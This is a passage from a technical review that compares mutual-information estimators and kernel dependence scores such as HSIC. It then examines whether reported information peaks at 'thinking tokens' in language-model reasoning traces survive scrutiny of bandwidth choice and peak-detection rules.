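McAllester and Stratos themselves recommend an estimator that has no guarantees. It computes MI as the difference between two entropies, each estimated from the average surprisal of a trained predictor. Apart from sampling error, each estimate is an upper bound on the true entropy, so their difference could be too high or too low. The usable information of Xu and colleagues has the same form, but they treat whatever the predictors miss as unusable information rather than as error.

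### Nearest neighbours

A popular alternative to bins is the Kraskov–Stögbauer–Grassberger (KSG) estimator, which comes from *Estimating Mutual Information*. For each sample, it finds the distance to the k-th nearest neighbour, using both variables together. It then counts how many samples lie within that distance in X alone, n_x, and in Y alone, n_y. The estimate is

ψ(k) + ψ(N) − average of [ψ(n_x + 1) + ψ(n_y + 1)]

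where ψ is the digamma function, which is close to the natural logarithm for large numbers. If X and Y are independent, many samples that are close in X are far apart in Y, so the counts are large and the estimate is near zero. If the variables are strongly dependent, neighbours in X tend to be neighbours in Y too, and the counts are small.

In the tests in *Estimating Mutual Information*, the estimates appeared to be exact for independent variables, which is where the plug-in estimator goes wrong. Their most common error is to be too low when the variables are strongly dependent. The formula limits how high an estimate can go, because the counts cannot fall below a minimum set by k. With 500 samples and k = 3, the estimate cannot exceed about 5.0 nats, whatever the true value.

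High dimensions are a bigger problem. Abdelaleem and colleagues argue that any method relying on local distances or densities needs far more than (A/a)^d samples, where A is the range of each coordinate, a is the size of the joint density's features, and d is the total number of dimensions. Even if a is half of A, two 10-dimensional variables need far more than 2^20 samples, or about a million. They say that traditional methods often break down beyond about ten dimensions in total, whereas a language model's hidden state has thousands.

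*Approximating mutual information of high-dimensional variables using learned representations* (2024) tries to avoid this problem by training a network to compress each variable, then applying a nearest-neighbour estimator to the compressed versions. On synthetic, normally distributed data, the method was stable for thousands of dimensions when the dependence between the variables had a low-dimensional structure.

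### Trained critics

The trained estimators MINE, SMILE and InfoNCE all rely on an average of e^T over mismatched pairs, where T is the critic's score for a pair. This average is hard to estimate because a few very rare pairs can dominate it. McAllester and Stratos point out that an event with probability 1/N is missing from a sample of N at least a quarter of the time. If a missing pair has a very high score, the sample average is far too low and the estimated MI is too high.

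MINE uses this average directly, so its estimates vary widely, and in practice they can exceed the true MI even though the underlying formula is a lower bound. Its inventors published a proof that the number of samples it needs grows only polynomially. McAllester and Stratos found that the proof mistakenly applied a standard inequality to the range of T instead of the range of e^T. With this corrected, the number of samples required grows exponentially.

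SMILE limits e^T to a fixed range before averaging, which reduces variance but introduces bias. Abdelaleem and colleagues found that SMILE overestimated high MI. NWJ, a related estimator, replaces the logarithm of the average with a simpler term, which gives a looser bound with less variance.

InfoNCE takes a batch of K genuine pairs and tests how well the critic can pick out the true partner of each x from all K values of y:

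average over i of ln [ e^T(x_i, y_i) / ( (1/K) Σ_j e^T(x_i, y_j) ) ]

The sum in the denominator includes the genuine pair, so the fraction cannot exceed K and the estimate cannot exceed ln K. For a batch of 128 pairs, the ceiling is 4.85 nats, and doubling the batch raises it by only 0.69 nats. The score that Anwar and colleagues compute from 16 chains of thought has a similar ceiling of ln 16, or 2.77 nats. InfoNCE is stable, and its errors are usually underestimates. When an InfoNCE value is close to ln K, we can infer only that the true MI is probably at least that large.

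Critics can also overfit. When Abdelaleem and colleagues trained them on a fixed data set, the training score rose past the true MI with no visible change in the curve, while the held-out score peaked and then collapsed. Training for a fixed number of rounds can therefore give almost any value.

### Benchmarks with known answers

Measuring an estimator's error requires data with a known MI. Most tests have used normal distributions. In 2023, Czyż and colleagues published a suite of 40 data sets with up to 50 dimensions per variable, including heavy-tailed distributions and normal data twisted into spirals. With 10,000 samples, a simple version of InfoNCE came close to the true MI on many of them but was too low on the harder ones. It gave 1.4 nats instead of 1.62 for a 50-dimensional normal distribution, and 0.6 instead of 1.02 for a three-dimensional spiral.

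Lee and Rhee (2024), in *A Benchmark Suite for Evaluating Neural Mutual Information Estimators on Unstructured Datasets*, extended such tests to images and text. For text, they used the language model BERT to turn film reviews labelled positive or negative into vectors. Each pair consists of two different reviews with the same label, so the label is all they share, and the MI is ln 2, or 0.693 nats. Joining ten such pairs end to end gives a pair of vectors with 7,680 numbers each and an MI of 6.93 nats. For values in between, they used a second review with the opposite label with a chosen probability.

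The table shows the root mean squared error, converted to nats. The SMILE results are for its tightest clipping.

| Estimator | Text, true MI 1.39 | Text, true MI 6.93 | Images, true MI 6.93 | Normal data, true MI 6.93 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| InfoNCE | 0.28 | 2.92 | 2.84 | 2.97 |
| MINE | 0.27 | 0.99 | 1.25 | 0.97 |
| NWJ | 0.27 | 1.13 | 0.87 | 2.07 |
| SMILE | 0.22 | 0.39 | 1.42 | 0.83 |

The choice of estimator hardly matters when MI is low, but it matters a lot when MI is high. The best choice then depends on the data. SMILE was the most accurate of these four on text and normally distributed data, but NWJ was on images. Deeper critic networks did not help in any of the three domains.

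The number of dimensions did not matter much either. When Lee and Rhee resized the same images from 100 to 10,000 pixels, the MINE estimate stayed at 99.6% or 99.7% of the true value. Estimation became harder as the two variables shared more independent facts, and estimates became unreliable above roughly 4 shared facts for normally distributed data, 36 for images and 64 for text.

The text results are encouraging, but the test was easy because Lee and Rhee had fine-tuned BERT on the same labels, so a very simple classifier could read the label from the vector. The estimates were less reliable in their experiment on the layers of an image network, where the information was harder to read. By the data-processing inequality, an earlier layer carries at least as much information as a later one. Yet the estimates were low in the early layers and accurate only near the top, which, taken literally,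 would mean that the network created information.

### When the dependence is simple

Abdelaleem and colleagues make the strongest case for trusting these estimators in high dimensions. They argue that the number of samples needed depends on the dimension of the dependence between the variables, not the dimension of the data. Two variables may each have 500 coordinates but be related only through ten underlying quantities. An estimator that finds those quantities needs only enough data to cover a ten-dimensional space.

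Their main test uses exactly this structure. They drew ten pairs of correlated normal variables with a total MI of 2.77 nats (4 bits) and passed each set of ten through its own random neural network, which turned it into 500 numbers. They then applied the following procedure:

1. Split the data into γ equal parts, for γ from 1 to 10, train a critic on each part, and average the estimates for each γ.
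2. For each critic, find the point in training where the held-out score peaks, and report the training score at that point.
3. Repeat with more coordinates in the critic's internal representation until the estimate stops rising.
4. Plot the average estimate against γ. If the points lie close to a straight line, extend it to γ = 0, which corresponds to unlimited data.

The last step works because, with enough data, bias shrinks roughly in proportion to 1/N. If the curve bends too much, the researcher drops the smallest subsets and tries again. If that leaves only γ of 5 or less, the researcher reports that the MI cannot be estimated. Reporting the training score goes against normal machine-learning practice, but Abdelaleem and colleagues argue that the held-out score is too low on average because the critic was not optimised for the held-out data.

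With 256 samples, the procedure gave 2.84 ± 0.14 nats, which agrees with the true value of 2.77. On the same problem, the KSG estimator gave between about 0.7 and 1.9 nats, and extrapolation did not correct the error. The compression method from *Approximating mutual information of high-dimensional variables using learned representations* gave 0.45 nats with 256 samples and 1.1 with 16,384. A method based on diffusion models gave 91 nats in one version and 285 in another. These comparisons come from the first procedure's inventors, who also designed the test problem, but the gaps are large.

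The procedure also worked on images. Each pair was two different pictures of the same handwritten digit, one rotated and scaled, the other with added noise. The digit carries ln 10 = 2.30 nats, and 16,384 pairs gave an estimate of 2.17 ± 0.08. Judging from the curve, fewer than about 4,000 pairs would give too low a value.

The results were much worse when Abdelaleem and colleagues kept the MI at 2.77 nats but spread it over 100 underlying quantities instead of ten. InfoNCE then found only part of the MI, even with about 100,000 samples. With 500 quantities, the estimate stayed far below the true value however large the critic was. Their analysis of normally distributed data explains why. The number of samples needed just to detect the dependence grows with the square of the number of underlying quantities, divided by the MI. At the same MI, ten times as many quantities require about 100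 times as many samples.

### Can the procedure detect its own failures?

An estimator's failures are much less harmful if users can detect them. Abdelaleem and colleagues present their checks as the main advantage over earlier estimators. The checks catch some failures, but several wrong estimates in their own results passed.

With 16,384 samples of the 500-dimensional data, the procedure gave 2.56 ± 0.07 nats. The line was straight, but the estimate was about three error bars below the true value of 2.77. On spirals with a true MI of 1.02, a small critic gave 0.69 ± 0.04 in three dimensions and 0.64 ± 0.04 in five. Both estimates passed the test for straightness even though they were too low. A larger critic gave 0.99 ± 0.05 and 1.04 ± 0.08, but the five-dimensional estimate failed the test even though it was right.

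They also applied the procedure to a different estimator, f-DIME, with 256 samples. It gave 0.79 ± 0.10 nats instead of 2.77 and passed again. In response, they added a check on whether the points lie consistently on one side of the line.

All these errors were underestimates, and Abdelaleem and colleagues report that their procedure never significantly overestimated the true value. Its estimates are therefore better evidence that a dependence exists than that a dependence is weak. They acknowledge that a straight line proves little if the critic poorly approximates the best one. Subsampling reveals errors that change with the amount of data, so it won't reveal that an estimate is wrong if the critic misses the same part of the dependence at every sample size.

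### Finding the dimension of a dependence

*Mutual Information and Task-Relevant Latent Dimensionality* (Gulati, Abdelaleem and colleagues, 2026) shows that using the third step of the procedure to count the underlying quantities often gives too high a number. The count is the number of critic coordinates at which the estimate stops rising, since the critic should need one for each quantity. The usual critic turns x and y into two separate vectors and takes their dot product. For normally distributed data with four underlying quantities, the estimate stopped rising at five coordinates, because the best critic for such data contains squares of the quantities as well as products, and a dot product needs more coordinates to represent the squares. The overestimate was much larger for eight clusters arranged along a single underlying quantity.

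Their solution is a "hybrid" critic, which still compresses x and y separately but passes the two vectors to a small network instead of multiplying them. It gave the right number in both cases, even when they added noise to the data. They also describe a shortcut that avoids training many critics. They train one with more coordinates than necessary, compute the singular values σ of the cross-covariance between its two compressed representations, and take (Σσ)² / Σσ² as the dimension. If d of the values are equal and the rest are zero, this gives exactly d. About 1,000 samples were enough for the two test problems.

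An inflated count can make a simple dependence look too complicated to estimate, though it does not make the MI estimate wrong. The hybrid critic is therefore a better test of whether a data set meets the low-dimension condition.

### Learning to estimate from examples

In *MIST*, Gritsai, Richards and colleagues (2025) generated 625,000 synthetic data sets with known MI and trained a neural network to predict the MI directly from the samples. The data sets had 10 to 500 samples, 2 to 32 dimensions, and MI values up to 40 nats. The trained network needs no critic and returns an estimate almost immediately.

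MIST was far more accurate than any rival on new data sets from the kinds of distribution it had trained on. With 300 to 500 samples, its typical error was about 0.5 nats, compared with 5.2 for the KSG estimator. On unfamiliar kinds of distribution, its typical error rose to about 3.0 nats, compared with 6.6 for KSG. More data did not reduce this error, which was about 2.8 nats with 10 to 100 samples. Even these distributions were fairly similar to the training ones, because the same software had generated both.

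MIST also failed two self-consistency tests, which check whether estimates obey the data-processing inequality and whether the MI of independent parts adds up. MIST learned from examples, so it isn't guaranteed to pass either. The main obstacle to using it on hidden states is their number of dimensions. Gritsai and colleagues found that accuracy suffered when the distribution was unfamiliar and also had more dimensions than the training data, and a hidden state has over a hundred times as many dimensions as their largest example. The hidden state would need heavy compression first, which might discard information.

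### Do hidden states meet the condition?

None of these tests used hidden states from a model working through a problem. Whether such states have a simple enough relationship to the answer depends partly on the kind of answer.

If there are only m possible answers, the dimension is at most m, because the best critic assigns one number to each combination of hidden state and answer. A multiple-choice test with four options therefore needs at most four coordinates per hidden state. There is no such limit when the answer is free text or when a researcher compares hidden states with other hidden states, so the researcher has to measure the dimension.

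Even when the dimension is low, the critic must be able to learn the relationship from the available samples. The earlier encryption example had only one bit to find, but a critic that can only add up its inputs would miss it even with unlimited data. Similarly, the hidden state at the end of a question determines the correct answer, but the critic may have to solve the problem to extract it. The random networks in Abdelaleem and colleagues' test were much easier to undo. Each had one hidden layer and spread ten quantities over 500 outputs, so the critic had many chances to recover each quantity.

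Pretraining can make the critic's task easier. When Abdelaleem and colleagues estimated the MI between noisy photographs of the same class of object, critics trained on raw pixels were still improving at about 100,000 samples, while critics given the output of a pretrained image network quickly reached a stable value. A language model's hidden states may offer a similar advantage for properties the model represents simply. But even a stable estimate includes only the information the critic can extract.

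A low estimate from hidden states may therefore mean only that the critic could not find the information, not that it is absent.

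## What does a kernel dependence score measure, and how far does it depend on bandwidth?

A kernel dependence score measures whether items that lie close together in one set of vectors also lie close together in another. The researcher decides what counts as close by setting the bandwidth, σ. Computing the score requires no critic and no training. With a proper comparison, the score is a sound test of whether two variables are related, but it is a poor measure of how much information they share, because the bandwidth can change the size of the score, which tokens stand out, and even whether a trace has any peaks.

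### How HSIC works

Ordinary covariance misses many relationships. If x is equally likely to be −1, 0 or 1 and y = x², their covariance is zero, although x determines y. But the covariance between x² and y is positive. Two variables are independent exactly when every bounded function of one has zero covariance with every bounded function of the other. Gretton, Bousquet and colleagues (2005) built the Hilbert-Schmidt Independence Criterion (HSIC) on this idea in *Measuring Statistical Dependence with Hilbert-Schmidt Norms*. HSIC adds up squared covariances over a large family of functions, which the kernel determines.

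Nobody has to list the functions, because the sum reduces to averages of similarities:

HSIC = E[k(x,x′) l(y,y′)] + E[k(x,x′)] E[l(y,y′)] − 2 E[ E_x′ k(x,x′) · E_y′ l(y,y′) ]

Here (x′, y′) is a second, independent draw, and the kernels k and l measure similarity in X and in Y. The first term is large when draws that are similar in X also tend to be similar in Y. If X and Y are independent, the other two terms cancel it exactly. The usual kernel for hidden states is Gaussian, which gives two vectors at distance d a similarity of exp(−d²/2σ²).

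### A calculation by hand

Suppose a researcher has the hidden states for four questions. Questions 1 and 2 have hidden states 20 units apart, and so do questions 3 and 4. Every other distance is 200. The vectors for the four answers are arranged in the same way. At σ = 50, a distance of 20 gives a similarity of 0.923, and a distance of 200 gives 0.0003. The estimator tr(KHLH)/(n−1)² then takes three steps:

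1. Write the similarities in a 4 × 4 table for the hidden states and another for the answers. Each has 1 on the diagonal, 0.923 for partners and 0.0003 elsewhere.
2. Centre each table by subtracting the row and column averages and adding back the overall average. All three averages are 0.481 here, so the entries become 0.519, 0.442 and −0.481.
3. Multiply the two tables entry by entry, add up the products and divide by (n−1)² = 9. The sum is 4 × 0.519² + 4 × 0.442² + 8 × 0.481² = 3.71, so the score is 0.412.

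Now rearrange the answers so that the answer to question 1 is close to that of question 3, and the answer to question 2 is close to that of question 4. Neighbouring questions no longer have neighbouring answers, and the score drops to 0.034. The gap between the two arrangements depends on σ:

| σ | Neighbours match | Neighbours do not match |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.333 | 0.333 |
| 10 | 0.309 | 0.301 |
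| 50 | 0.412 | 0.034 |
| 100 | 0.325 | 0.0076 |
| 400 | 0.0061 | 0.00007 |

### What HSIC shares with mutual information

Like mutual information, HSIC is zero when the variables are independent. With a suitable kernel, such as the Gaussian, it is zero only in that case. *Kernel-based Tests for Joint Independence* (2016) notes that the Gaussian kernel can detect any type of dependence in the large-sample limit.

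HSIC is also much easier to estimate than MI. The error of existing estimators shrinks in proportion to 1/√n, and *The Minimax Rate of HSIC Estimation* (Szabó and Kalinke, 2024) reports that no estimator can have a faster rate. No such rate holds for MI without assumptions about the distribution.

Away from zero, no formula can convert between HSIC and MI. In the example, each hidden state identifies its answer in both arrangements. If the four questions are equally likely and make up the whole distribution, the MI is ln 4 = 1.39 nats in every cell of the table, while HSIC ranges from 0.00007 to 0.412. The closest known link is for a different measure, the kernel mutual information. Gretton, Herbrich and colleagues (2005) introduced it in *Kernel Methods for Measuring Independence* and proved that it is an upper bound on one particular estimate of MI, but only near independence.

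Rescaling the data changes HSIC but not MI. Dividing all the vectors in the example by eight has the same effect as raising σ from 50 to 400, so the score falls from 0.412 to 0.006. Two models whose hidden states differ only in length would therefore get different scores at the same bandwidth.

HSIC doesn't obey the data-processing inequality either. If we replace each hidden state in the matching arrangement with the midpoint of its pair, we can no longer tell question 1 from question 2, and the MI with the answers halves to 0.69 nats. But HSIC rises from 0.412 to 0.427, because the states in each pair are now identical. A higher HSIC at a later layer or token may therefore mean only that the hidden states have become more tightly clustered.

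### The limits of the score

When σ is very small, every vector is similar only to itself. If all the vectors are distinct, both tables become the identity matrix and the score becomes 1/(n−1), whatever the data. This effect, sometimes called kernel collapse, is why both arrangements score 0.333 at σ = 1.

When σ is very large, all the similarities are close to 1, and the kernel is approximately 1 − d²/2σ². Centring removes the constant, and what remains is the ordinary inner product of the centred vectors, divided by σ². The score is then approximately

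(1/σ⁴) × the sum of the squared covariances between every coordinate of X and every coordinate of Y

When σ is large, doubling it divides the HSIC score by about 16. The score also no longer detects relationships such as y = x², where the covariance is zero, so HSIC loses its main advantage over simple correlation.

Within a realistic range of bandwidths, the same two hidden states can be scored as unrelated or nearly identical. Qian and colleagues chose σ by a grid search between 50 and 400, without stating what the search optimised. Two hidden states 200 units apart have a similarity of 0.0003 when σ is 50 and 0.88 when σ is 400. If a researcher picked the bandwidth that gave the clearest peaks, the peaks would partly reflect that choice.

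With a Gaussian kernel, the score, tr(KHLH)/(n − 1)², cannot exceed 1. Every similarity lies between 0 and 1, and each vector's similarity to itself is 1, so the diagonal of a centred table sums to at most n − 1. Centred tables have no negative eigenvalues, so tr(KHLH) is at most the product of the two diagonal sums, and therefore at most (n − 1)².

For more than two samples, the score's true upper limit is lower. If p is the average similarity in a table, the squared entries of the centred table average at most p − p², which is never more than ¼. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, the score for n samples is then at most n²/(4(n−1)²), which is 0.444 for four samples and 0.255 for a hundred.

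Some published scores are well above this ceiling. Qian and colleagues report average scores from 0.04 to 4.04, depending on the model, and six of their ten averages exceed 1. Yauw and colleagues, who follow the same implementation, report average peak heights of up to 3.14. The stated formula with a Gaussian kernel cannot produce scores this high, so the code must compute something else. If the code only multiplies the score by a constant, the peaks stay in the same places, because the rule for finding them compares each token's score with the rest of the trace. Any other difference could move the peaks.

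### The 2026 bandwidth sweep

The most direct evidence about bandwidth comes from Yauw and colleagues. They saved the hidden states of a 7-billion-parameter Qwen reasoning model on 200 problems in each of four domains, then recomputed the scores with five bandwidths. The table shows the percentage of problems with at least one peak.

| Domain | σ = 10 | σ = 25 | σ = 50 | σ = 100 | σ = 200 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
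| Mathematics | 52.0 | 52.0 | 62.5 | 82.5 | 94.0 |
| Code | 89.5 | 91.0 | 94.0 | 100 | 100 |
| Logic | 41.5 | 0 | 0 | 22.0 | 60.5 |
| Common sense | 46.5 | 9.5 | 4.0 | 22.0 | 88.0 |

The model and its reasoning are the same in every column. Of the 200 logic problems, 83 have a peak at σ = 10, none at 25 or 50, and 121 at 200. A constant change in scale cannot explain this, because it does not affect the peak rule. The bandwidth must change the scores of tokens in a trace relative to one another.

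As the bandwidth σ rises, the share of mathematics problems with a peak grows from about half to nearly all, while the share of code problems with a peak is always high. Yauw and colleagues describe both domains as robust to bandwidth because neither share falls as σ rises, but only the code share is robust. The number of peaks also rises, from an average of 9.4 at σ = 10 to 31.4 at σ = 100 among code problems with at least one peak.

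The lack of peaks in logic and common sense is at least partly due to the bandwidth of 50, because in the sweep the same hidden states produce peaks in most problems at σ = 200. This undermines the paper's explanation that this model's smaller hidden states make the kernel similarities collapse.

The tokens at the peaks also change with bandwidth. In logic, the most common peak tokens are punctuation at σ = 10 and words such as "So" and "The" at 100 and 200. In code, they include both punctuation and such words at 100. Yauw and colleagues describe a general shift from punctuation to meaningful reasoning words, but their appendix shows no such shift in mathematics, where the three most common peak tokens are punctuation, whitespace or digits at every bandwidth. In common sense, reasoning words appear at σ = 10, disappear at 25 and 50, and return at 100. A researcher could therefore choose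 a bandwidth to show either that peaks fall on words of reflection or that they fall on commas.

The sweep's figures for σ = 50 match the main results only for logic, although both use the same model and bandwidth and the appendix reports an exact match. For code, the main results give 79.5% and the sweep gives 94.0%, a difference of 29 problems out of 200. The differences are smaller for common sense (1.5% and 4.0%) and mathematics (63.0% and 62.5%). The two calculations therefore differ in some unreported way, but this does not explain the variation across the sweep, because a single script produced all of the sweep's figures. Yauw and colleagues did not run a sweep on their other two models.

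### Choosing a bandwidth

The most common way to choose σ is the median heuristic, which sets it from the median distance between the vectors in the sample. This keeps most similarities away from 0 and 1. Rescaling the data also leaves the score unchanged, because σ scales with the data. *Kernel-based Tests for Joint Independence* reports that the heuristic does quite well in many applications. Garreau, Jitkrittum and Kanagawa (2017), in *Large sample analysis of the median heuristic*, also call it a safe choice in many circumstances, but say there is little theory to explain why.

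The term "median heuristic" refers to more than one rule for setting the bandwidth σ. *Kernel-based Tests for Joint Independence* sets 2σ² equal to the median squared distance, so two vectors at the median distance have a similarity of 0.37. Yauw and colleagues set σ itself equal to the median distance, which gives a similarity of 0.61. For wide kernels, this difference alone can change the score by a factor of four.

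More seriously, the median distance may be unrelated to the distances that matter. In the four-question example, the median is 200. At σ = 200, partners have a similarity of 0.995, so the score hardly responds to differences between questions 1 and 2. *Optimal Kernel Choice for Score Function-based Causal Discovery* (2024) gives a toy example in which the median heuristic fits the data badly and leads to the wrong relationships between variables.

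Yauw and colleagues used the median heuristic to calculate a new σ for each problem with their Llama model, but fixed σ at 50 for their two Qwen models. They acknowledge that peak rates and heights therefore cannot be compared between models. Heights are hard to compare even between problems for the Llama model, because σ differs for each one.

No single bandwidth may be good enough for hidden states with thousands of dimensions. *On the Decreasing Power of Kernel and Distance based Nonparametric Hypothesis Tests* (2014) shows that kernel tests lose power as the number of dimensions grows, using bandwidths from far below the median distance to far above it. One response is to learn the kernel from data. *Learning Adaptive Kernels for Statistical Independence Tests* describes kernels that concentrate on the dimensions that matter instead of only adjusting the bandwidth. The final test then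 needs separate data, because a kernel tuned to find dependence in one sample tends to find it there even when the variables are independent.

The score still depends on bandwidth after it is normalised. Centred kernel alignment divides HSIC(X,Y) by the square root of HSIC(X,X) × HSIC(Y,Y), which gives a number between 0 and 1. In the example, the matching arrangement scores 1 at every bandwidth. The non-matching arrangement scores 0.08 at σ = 50, but 0.97 at σ = 10 and 1 at σ = 1, so a narrow enough kernel makes unrelated neighbours look perfectly aligned.

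Matrix-based entropy, which Skean and colleagues (2025) applied to the layers of language models, also starts from a table of similarities. Dividing the table by n makes its eigenvalues add up to 1, and the matrix-based entropy is the entropy of those eigenvalues treated as probabilities. With a Gaussian kernel, the four hidden states in the example have a matrix-based entropy of 1.39 nats at σ = 1, 0.86 at σ = 50 and 0.23 at σ = 400. Their ordinary entropy is ln 4 = 1.39 nats at every bandwidth. Matrix-based entropy measures how spread out the vectors are, which may be useful for comparing layers, but a fall in it does not mean that the model has lost information. Replacing the Gaussian kernel with a plain dot product avoids the choice of bandwidth, but the result still depends on the relative sizes of the coordinates.

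### Finding out what zero looks like

The usual HSIC estimator is biased upwards, so it gives positive scores even for independent variables. Gretton, Fukumizu and colleagues, in *A Kernel Statistical Test of Independence*, calculated how large these scores are on average. For the version that divides by n² instead of (n−1)², the expected score under independence is

(1 − a)(1 − b) / n

where a and b are the average similarities between two independent draws of X and of Y. With 100 samples, this is 0.0016 if both averages are 0.6, and 0.0098 if both are 0.01. Narrowing the kernel can therefore raise the score sixfold when there is no dependence to find.

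A bias-corrected estimator leaves out each vector's similarity to itself and adjusts the remaining terms so that the average under independence is zero. At σ = 50, it gives 0.568 for the matching arrangement and −0.284 for the other. Of the 24 possible orders of the four answers, 8 keep the neighbours together and get the first score, while 16 separate them and get the second, so the average is zero. The version in PyTorch replaces negative scores with zero, which brings back some of the bias and raises the average in this example to 0.189.

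Correcting the average does not show whether a particular score is surprisingly high. Gretton and colleagues recommend a permutation test for this, at least for text. The researcher keeps X fixed, shuffles Y many times, recalculates the score each time, and checks whether the real score exceeds, say, 95% of the shuffled ones. In the four-question example, a third of the shuffles score as high as the matching arrangement, so four questions are too few for even the highest possible score to be evidence of dependence.

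A kernel dependence test may need few samples. Gretton and colleagues tested whether English paragraphs from Canadian parliamentary records were related to their French translations. For the null comparison, they paired each English paragraph with a random French one on the same topic, so that topic alone could not distinguish the translations. With a kernel that compares short strings of characters, the permutation test detected the translations every time from ten pairs and gave false alarms in 5% to 9% of the null comparisons. A method that requires less computation, because it approximates the null distribution with a formula, never detected them at that sample size.

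HSIC is most reliable as a test for whether two variables are dependent. If the researcher fixes the kernel in advance and the sampled pairs are independent of one another, the permutation test controls the false-alarm rate at any bandwidth. A bad bandwidth only makes the test more likely to miss a real dependence. A researcher who tries several bandwidths and reports the highest score can still get a valid test by also taking the highest score across those bandwidths for every shuffle.

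Hidden states and correct answers are dependent even in an untrained model, because the hidden states identify the question. When such a test rejects independence, it shows that the kernel has detected some of this dependence. It does not show that one token carries more information than another, which is what a peak is supposed to indicate.

### Scoring a single pair

HSIC, like MI, describes a whole distribution. Researchers who want a score for one case can use pointwise HSIC, which Yokoi, Kobayashi and colleagues (2018) introduced in *Pointwise HSIC* as a kernel counterpart to pointwise mutual information. For a pair (x, y), it is the average over other pairs (x′, y′) of

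k̃(x, x′) × l̃(y, y′)

where the tilde marks a centred similarity. The score is high if the cases that resemble x in the sample tend to have outcomes that resemble y. It can be negative, and its average over the distribution is HSIC.

Yokoi and colleagues designed pointwise HSIC for sentences. Pointwise mutual information is hard to estimate for sentences because the same sentence rarely occurs twice, but pointwise HSIC can learn from similar sentences. In a test of choosing the best reply in a dialogue, it was more accurate than an estimate of pointwise mutual information from a neural language model, and thousands of times faster to train. Its scores still depend on the bandwidth when the kernel is Gaussian.

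To apply a kernel dependence score to reasoning, a researcher could collect hidden states from comparable points in the model's answers to many questions, pair each state with the correct answer, and calculate how much each pair contributes to the score. Each contribution would be a score for one token in one trace, but it would depend on the other questions in the sample.

Yauw and colleagues instead define a token's score using only that token's hidden state and a single answer vector. Taken literally, this is a sample of one, so each table of similarities has a single entry. Centring turns that entry into zero, and the formula then divides zero by zero. To get a number, the code must build its tables from a larger sample, such as other questions, other tokens or the individual coordinates of the two vectors. Each choice would measure a different kind of dependence.

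## Do the reported information peaks in reasoning traces hold up?

The published rule finds peaks in most of the models researchers have tried, but the evidence does not show that these peaks mark moments when a model holds more information about the answer. The rule would flag similar numbers of tokens in random data, and neither of the two main papers compares the score for a problem's own answer with the score for another problem's answer. In the 2026 follow-up, problems that a model always solved had peaks about as often as problems it sometimes missed.

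### How Qian and colleagues found the peaks

Qian and colleagues studied six reasoning models with 7 to 70 billion parameters. DeepSeek made five of them by giving existing Qwen and Llama models extra training in reasoning, and the sixth was QwQ-32B. The procedure had three steps:

1. Draw 100 problems at random from the training part of MATH, a collection of competition problems with worked solutions, and have the model answer them.
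2. Score each token the model writes by computing HSIC between its last-layer hidden state and that of the correct answer, with a bandwidth between 50 and 400. The published version of Qian and colleagues' paper specifies that this "answer" is the whole worked solution, including the reasoning.
3. Call a token a peak if its score is more than 1.5 interquartile ranges above the third quartile of its trace.

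The model uses the hidden state in step 2 to choose the token, so it computes that state before reading the token. The state used to choose "Wait" therefore usually comes from the end of the previous sentence.

In the table, peak height is the average distance of the peaks from their trace's median, measured in interquartile ranges. Each arrow points from the model before reasoning training to the reasoning model.

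| Reasoning model | Peaks per trace | Share of tokens | Mean score | Peak height |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-7B | 2.6 | 0.5% | 2.20 → 3.30 | 2.63 → 2.75 |
| Llama-8B | 24.5 | 4.8% | 0.09 → 0.13 | 3.36 → 4.52 |
| Qwen-14B | 18.3 | 3.6% | 1.31 → 3.35 | 2.65 → 3.08 |
| Qwen-32B | 10.8 | 2.1% | 1.77 → 4.04 | 2.55 → 2.60 |
| Llama-70B | 16.6 | 3.2% | 0.04 → 0.06 | 2.43 → 3.29 |
| QwQ-32B | 5.4 | 1.1% | – | – |

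The traces averaged 490 to 512 tokens, and those from Llama-70B averaged exactly 512.00, so generation evidently stopped at 512 tokens. Full responses to such problems are often much longer. *Do Thinking Tokens Help or Trap?* (2025) reports that just discouraging certain words saved about 1,000 tokens per response on MATH500, a set of 500 similar problems. Many of the curves probably cover only the opening of a solution, before the model reaches its answer.

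### The case for the peaks

Qian and colleagues support their interpretation with several kinds of evidence. The peaks appear in every model they tested, across two model families and a tenfold range of sizes. Reasoning training raises the mean score and the peak height in all five pairs of models. Peak height also rises in all four further comparisons on GPQA (graduate-level science questions) and MedQA (medical exam questions).

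The words at the peaks also seem consistent with a role in reasoning. Qian and colleagues converted each peak state into the model's most likely token at that point. The most common tokens included "So", "Let", "Hmm", "Okay" and "Wait", which often come just before a model checks its work or changes its approach. They call these words thinking tokens.

They then set the probability of some thinking tokens to zero, so that the model could not write them, and compared the result with banning the same number of other tokens chosen at random. Accuracy on mathematics benchmarks dropped considerably when they banned thinking tokens but hardly changed when they banned the others. The drop was not perfectly steady. When a model could not write "Wait", it sometimes wrote "But wait" instead, and accuracy partly recovered.

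The finding led to two practical methods. In representation recycling, the model runs a hidden state through the same layer twice whenever it writes a thinking token. This improved both models tested on all three benchmarks, with a relative gain of 20% for Llama-8B on AIME24, a set of hard competition problems. The other method appends a thinking token when the model has finished, so that it keeps reasoning. On GSM8K, a set of school-level word problems, Llama-8B normally stopped improving after 1,024 tokens but kept improving with this method. On AIME24, the method sometimes did slightly worse at intermediate lengths than the model did without it, and did better only beyond 6,144 tokens.

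The words at the peaks matter more than we would expect if the peaks were meaningless, and any rival explanation has to account for this.

### How many peaks would random data have?

The peak rule finds outliers, which are rare by definition, yet Qian and colleagues treat the rarity of the peaks as a sign that they occur at key moments. If the scores in a trace were independent random numbers from a normal distribution, the rule would still flag 0.35% of them, or about 1.8 tokens in a trace of 510, and these peaks would have an average height of 2.2.

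Many quantities that cannot be negative have a skewed distribution instead. In an exponential distribution with mean 1, the third quartile is ln 4 and the interquartile range is ln 3, so the threshold is ln 4 + 1.5 ln 3. About 4.8% of values (¼ × 3^(−1.5)) lie above it, or about 25 tokens per trace, and their average height is 3.0.

The reported shares, from 0.5% to 4.8%, cover almost exactly the range these two distributions would give. The peak heights for the Qwen models are also within or just above the range expected from the distributions. Only the two Llama models have clearly higher peaks than the exponential distribution would give. The number of peaks is therefore no evidence that anything happens at them. The words at the peaks are better evidence, because random scores would not repeatedly peak at "So" and "Hmm".

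The comparison with the models before reasoning training has a different weakness. The two models in each pair write different texts, and a model without reasoning training may write "Hmm" and "Wait" less often. One could separate the effect of the text from that of the hidden states by feeding the reasoning model's text into the earlier model and recomputing the scores. If the peaks stayed the same, the training would have changed what the model writes rather than how much information its hidden states contain about the answer. Qian and colleagues do not report this test.

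### What the score compares

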